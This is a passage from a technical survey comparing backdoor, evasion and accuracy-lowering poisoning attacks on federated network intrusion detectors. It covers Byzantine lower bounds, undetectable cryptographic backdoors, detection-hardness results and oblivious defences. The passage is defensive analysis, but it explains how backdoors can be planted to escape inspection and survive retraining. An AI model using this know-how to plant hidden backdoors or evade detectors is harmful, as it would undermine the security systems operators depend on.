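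For example, suppose ten sites train a model with one parameter, $x$. The best value is 0 for nine of the sites and 1 for the tenth, and each site's loss is half the squared distance from its own best value. If the tenth site is honest, the best shared value is the average, 0.1. If it is malicious, the best value for the honest sites is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it ends up with the same $x$. That value is at least 0.05 from the best one in at least one of the two cases, no matter how long the server trains.

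In general, let $q$ be the share of malicious clients, and let $\zeta^2$ limit the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. Let $f$ be the honest clients' average loss. For any training algorithm, there are cases in which the final parameters $\hat x$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|^2\;\ge\;K\,q\,\zeta^2$$

where $K$ is a constant. A gradient of zero would mean that training had reached the best value for the honest clients. In the example, $q$ is 0.1 and $\zeta^2$ is 0.09, so $q\zeta^2$ is 0.009. The best compromise, $x=0.05$, leaves a squared gradient of 0.0025. Bareilles and colleagues' lower bound concerns a single combining step, but this one covers the whole of training.

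The bound can be avoided if a model is large enough to fit every honest site's data at once. The honest gradients then shrink to zero, and an attacker's update stands out more and more. Karimireddy and colleagues expect this to hold in most realistic settings. It seems less certain for intrusion detectors, because a nightly backup at one company may look just like data theft at another, and if the features are the same, no single label is correct for both.

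The premise is therefore true, but it doesn't by itself distinguish backdoors from accuracy-lowering poisoning. They differ in how the attacker can use the remaining influence. If triggered flows made up one in 100,000 flows, a backdoor that turned all of them from alarms into misses would lower accuracy by 0.001 percentage points. A defence could keep average accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of its normal level and still leave a backdoor that always works. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy has to cause errors across much more of the traffic.

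In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) built backdoors around such rare inputs, which they call edge cases. In one test, the attacker labelled photographs of a particular airline's planes as trucks. The attack was weaker when honest clients also had some of these photographs with the correct label. But in a test of Krum, Krum never selected a client that had any of these photographs. This kept out the attacker that trained on poisoned data, but also the honest clients whose data would have weakened the backdoor.

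### Evasion leaves nothing in training to inspect

A client that plans to evade the detector can send honest updates, so no check on updates can find it. Of the reasons to think these attacks are harder to defend against, this one has the fewest exceptions. Unlike a dormant backdoor, however, evasion requires sending altered traffic across the network, where a second detector could look for signs of alteration.

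This is harder than it sounds. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone who can reliably detect altered inputs could also build a classifier that withstands changes half as large. Suppose a detector handles every change of up to four seconds in a flow's duration, either by classifying the altered flow correctly or by rejecting it. The classifier works like this:

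1. It runs the detector on the flow. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it.
2. If the detector rejects the flow, the classifier searches for another flow within two seconds of it that the detector accepts.
3. It uses the label of the flow it finds.

If an attacker stretched a three-second flow to five seconds, this search covers the original flow, so it always finds something. Anything it finds is within four seconds of the original, where the detector's labels are correct.

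Tramèr applied this to 14 published detection methods for images. The reported results for 12 of them, if correct, would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. Later tests completely broke many of the methods. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). These results are a reason to doubt that Bunzel and Siwakoti's near-perfect detection rates would hold against an attacker who knew their method.

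The search in the second step may take far too much computation, so the proof doesn't yield a usable classifier. The proof also fits traffic less well than images, because it measures changes by a distance that is the same in both directions, while a sender can pad packets but can't make the target send fewer replies. NIST cites two studies, one on network intrusion detection and one on malicious traffic classification, which found that attacks developed for images often produce traffic that can't exist.

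Real attackers may not need such attacks to evade detection. NIST describes a commercial phishing page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 evasion attempts among them, all using simple tricks like cropping or blurring an image. For network traffic, the equivalent tricks would be padding packets and delaying them.

### What the hardness theorems cover

Wang and colleagues prove that a model vulnerable to evasion is also vulnerable to backdoors, under certain conditions. Take one layer of a network with weights $W$, and let $z_i$ be the values that the layer receives for flow $i$. Suppose an attacker knows how to disguise certain attack flows, and let $\tilde z_j$ be what the layer would receive for the disguised version of flow $j$. The attacker looks for new weights $W'$ with

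$$W'z_i=Wz_i\ \text{ for ordinary flows},\qquad W'z_j=W\tilde z_j\ \text{ for the chosen flows}$$

The changed layer treats ordinary flows as before and the chosen flows as if the attacker had disguised them. If the vectors $z$ are linearly independent, such weights exist, and

$$\|W'-W\|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of chosen flows, ε limits the size of the disguise, and ρ is small when some flows look nearly the same to the layer. With ε = 0.1, ρ = 2 and 25 chosen flows, a change of at most 0.25 is enough. The easier a detector is to evade, the smaller the change that plants the backdoor.

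The condition is strict, because linear independence requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are flows. Aljumaily and colleagues' detector has layers with 80 and 24 inputs, so the theorem could cover at most 80 of their 222,947 flows. Their backdoor worked anyway, so the theorem isn't needed to explain such attacks. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, and a client still has to get them into the averaged model. Most importantly, it compares backdoors with evasion, so it can't show that either is harder to stop than accuracy-lowering poisoning.

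Wang and colleagues also prove that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They define this check as deciding whether the network labels every possible input correctly. Every detector without a backdoor would fail it too, because all detectors make some mistakes. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and NIST notes that formal methods can verify some small networks.

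They also argue that gradient-based searches are unlikely to find a backdoor in an extremely rare region. Their example is a network that behaves differently only when the average of all features is high. The printed cut-off is an average of one half, but half of their uniformly distributed inputs would exceed that. A cut-off of three quarters fixes the argument, because with 80 features, at most one input in 22,000 would then be in the backdoor's region.

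*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone hired to train a company's model could plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. In one construction, the trainer adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature and changes the model's output if it finds one. Only the holder of a secret key can create valid signatures, so someone who can only query the model can't feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the original.

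In another construction, the trainer uses the correct data and algorithm but tampers with the random numbers that start the training. For certain simple networks, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to all the parameters and training data.

Both constructions give the attacker control of the training, which few participants in a federation have.

| How the backdoor enters | Who could do this in a federation | What the theory shows |
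|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | A malicious client | A defender with enough labelled triggers can work out the rule |
| Random numbers used in training | Whoever sets up the training, usually the server | In some simple networks, no efficient test can detect it |
| Parameters written directly | The server, or a client whose model replaces the shared one | Queries alone can't reveal it |

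The undetectable backdoors are therefore mainly a reason to be careful about who runs the server. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable to someone with full access to the model. The signature method is even harder to use with network traffic, because the attacker would have to send real packets that encode a signature, typically hundreds of bits long, in a few dozen flow features.

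Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a related problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), where the defence has to work against a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning. With realistic limits, it is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible for models complex enough that their workings can be hidden. This suggests that a simple detector may be safer than a complex one, though the result doesn't establish whether a typical traffic classifier is simple enough to defend.

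### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

A backdoor that can't be detected may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Their method grew out of a way to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$ safely, pick a random number $u$ and use

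$$C(x,+,y)=P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The $u$ cancels, so the answer is still $x+y$, but the program now works on random inputs instead of the particular pair that someone may have tampered with. The chance that at least one of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

A detector can use this method only if the correct verdict on one flow can be worked out from the verdicts on other, random flows. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. This assumption is about the traffic, so the model could contain any backdoor. The boundary between attacks and benign traffic may not be that simple. If it is, an operator might be able to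 learn it from scratch, and the method is useful only when it takes less work than that.

Randomised smoothing, a common defence against evasion, fails against backdoors. It classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common verdict. This helps if most inputs near the altered one still get the correct verdict, but an attacker who controls training can make the model give the wrong verdict on all of them.

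### Why two studies from October 2026 differ

Aljumaily and colleagues found that trimmed mean stopped a backdoor almost completely. Tusar and Sazid concluded that no defence reduced a strong backdoor on their main dataset. Both studies used ten clients, two of them malicious in the main tests, but differed in many other ways.

| | Aljumaily and colleagues | Tusar and Sazid |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sets the three least informative features to a fixed value | Adds a fixed amount to the first few features |
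| Other attack at the same time | None | Sign flipping |
| Dirichlet α | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Training rounds | 30 | 3 to 5 |
| Hidden layers | One, with 24 units | Two, with 128 and 64 units |
| Runs per experiment | 10 | 6 |
| Results for trimmed mean | ASR of about 5% | None |

Most of the apparent conflict arises because Tusar and Sazid give no results for the rule that worked in the other study (last row). The defences that both studies examined compare clients with a clean root set, and a strong backdoor got past them in each study.

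Trimmed mean might also have failed against Tusar and Sazid's trigger. They chose its features by position, so some of them probably matter for ordinary detection. Honest sites' changes could then hide the malicious values. Their larger network may also leave more room for a backdoor, since it has about 14,000 parameters on the 41-feature dataset, compared with 2,319 in the other study.

The short training and the sign flipping make the comparison less certain. Reversing an update that contains a backdoor would also reverse the backdoor, so it matters how a client combines the two attacks. The next step is to test trimmed mean against both triggers in the same federation, and then against an attacker who designs the backdoor to survive trimming.

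### When lowering accuracy is harder to prevent

Aljumaily and colleagues' results also show that backdoors aren't always harder to prevent than accuracy-lowering attacks. Trimmed mean stopped most of the backdoor, but adaptive attackers trying to lower accuracy still reduced the detector's macro-F1 somewhat. Multi-Krum resisted those attackers but often let the backdoor through. FedAvg stopped neither attack, and the accuracy-lowering one could make the detector useless.

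These results can't be compared directly, because a small loss of macro-F1 is spread across all traffic, while the attack success rate (ASR) covers only the attacker's own flows. Still, which type of attack is harder to defend against clearly depends on the aggregation rule. It also depends on the attacker's knowledge, because only the accuracy-lowering attackers had adapted to a defence.

Defenders have another advantage against backdoors and evasion because a trigger or disguise has to work as real packets, while an attacker who only wants to lower accuracy can send the server any numbers as an update. Defenders lose this advantage when the detector learns to accept ordinary attack traffic, as in the Mirai attack on DÏoT.

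### A verdict for each sense

The table compares backdoors and evasion with accuracy-lowering poisoning.

| Sense | Backdoor | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Harder, if the test traffic doesn't contain the trigger | Harder |
| Prevent | Depends on the combining rule and the trigger | Harder for the server, though traffic limits the attacker |
| Remove | Harder | Nothing to remove, and the weakness remains |
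| Prove absent | Much harder | Harder, except for small changes |

Evasion is harder to notice than accuracy-lowering poisoning because a missed attack raises no alarm and the detector's test scores stay the same. It is also harder to prevent because the server can't exclude the attacker during training, and a member of the federation can practise on the model. But an evader has to disguise each attack successfully, and adversarial training or a second detector can make this harder.

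To remove accuracy-lowering poisoning, an operator can exclude the malicious client and go back to an earlier version of the model or continue training. Test scores show whether this worked. The same steps may remove a backdoor, but the operator doesn't know which earlier version was clean and can't confirm the repair with ordinary tests. Further training may not work either, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. With evasion, the operator can retrain on the altered traffic, but the attacker can then look for another change.

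Proving absence is where the difference is largest. If an operator tests $n$ independent flows, the measured accuracy $\hat A$ is close to the true accuracy $A$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat A-A|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2nt^2}$$

With 100,000 test flows, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by a percentage point or more is at most four in a billion. The test therefore limits the total harm that poisoning could do on similar traffic, though it doesn't prove that nobody poisoned the model. It isn't useful for detecting a trigger that almost never occurs in the test traffic.

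For evasion, randomised smoothing and formal verification can prove that no change below a certain size alters the detector's verdict. An attacker who stretches a flow from two seconds to five may far exceed that size. The proofs also depend on who trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 constructions imply that a dishonest trainer could deliver a detector that the trainer can evade with a small change to any flow, but that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one.
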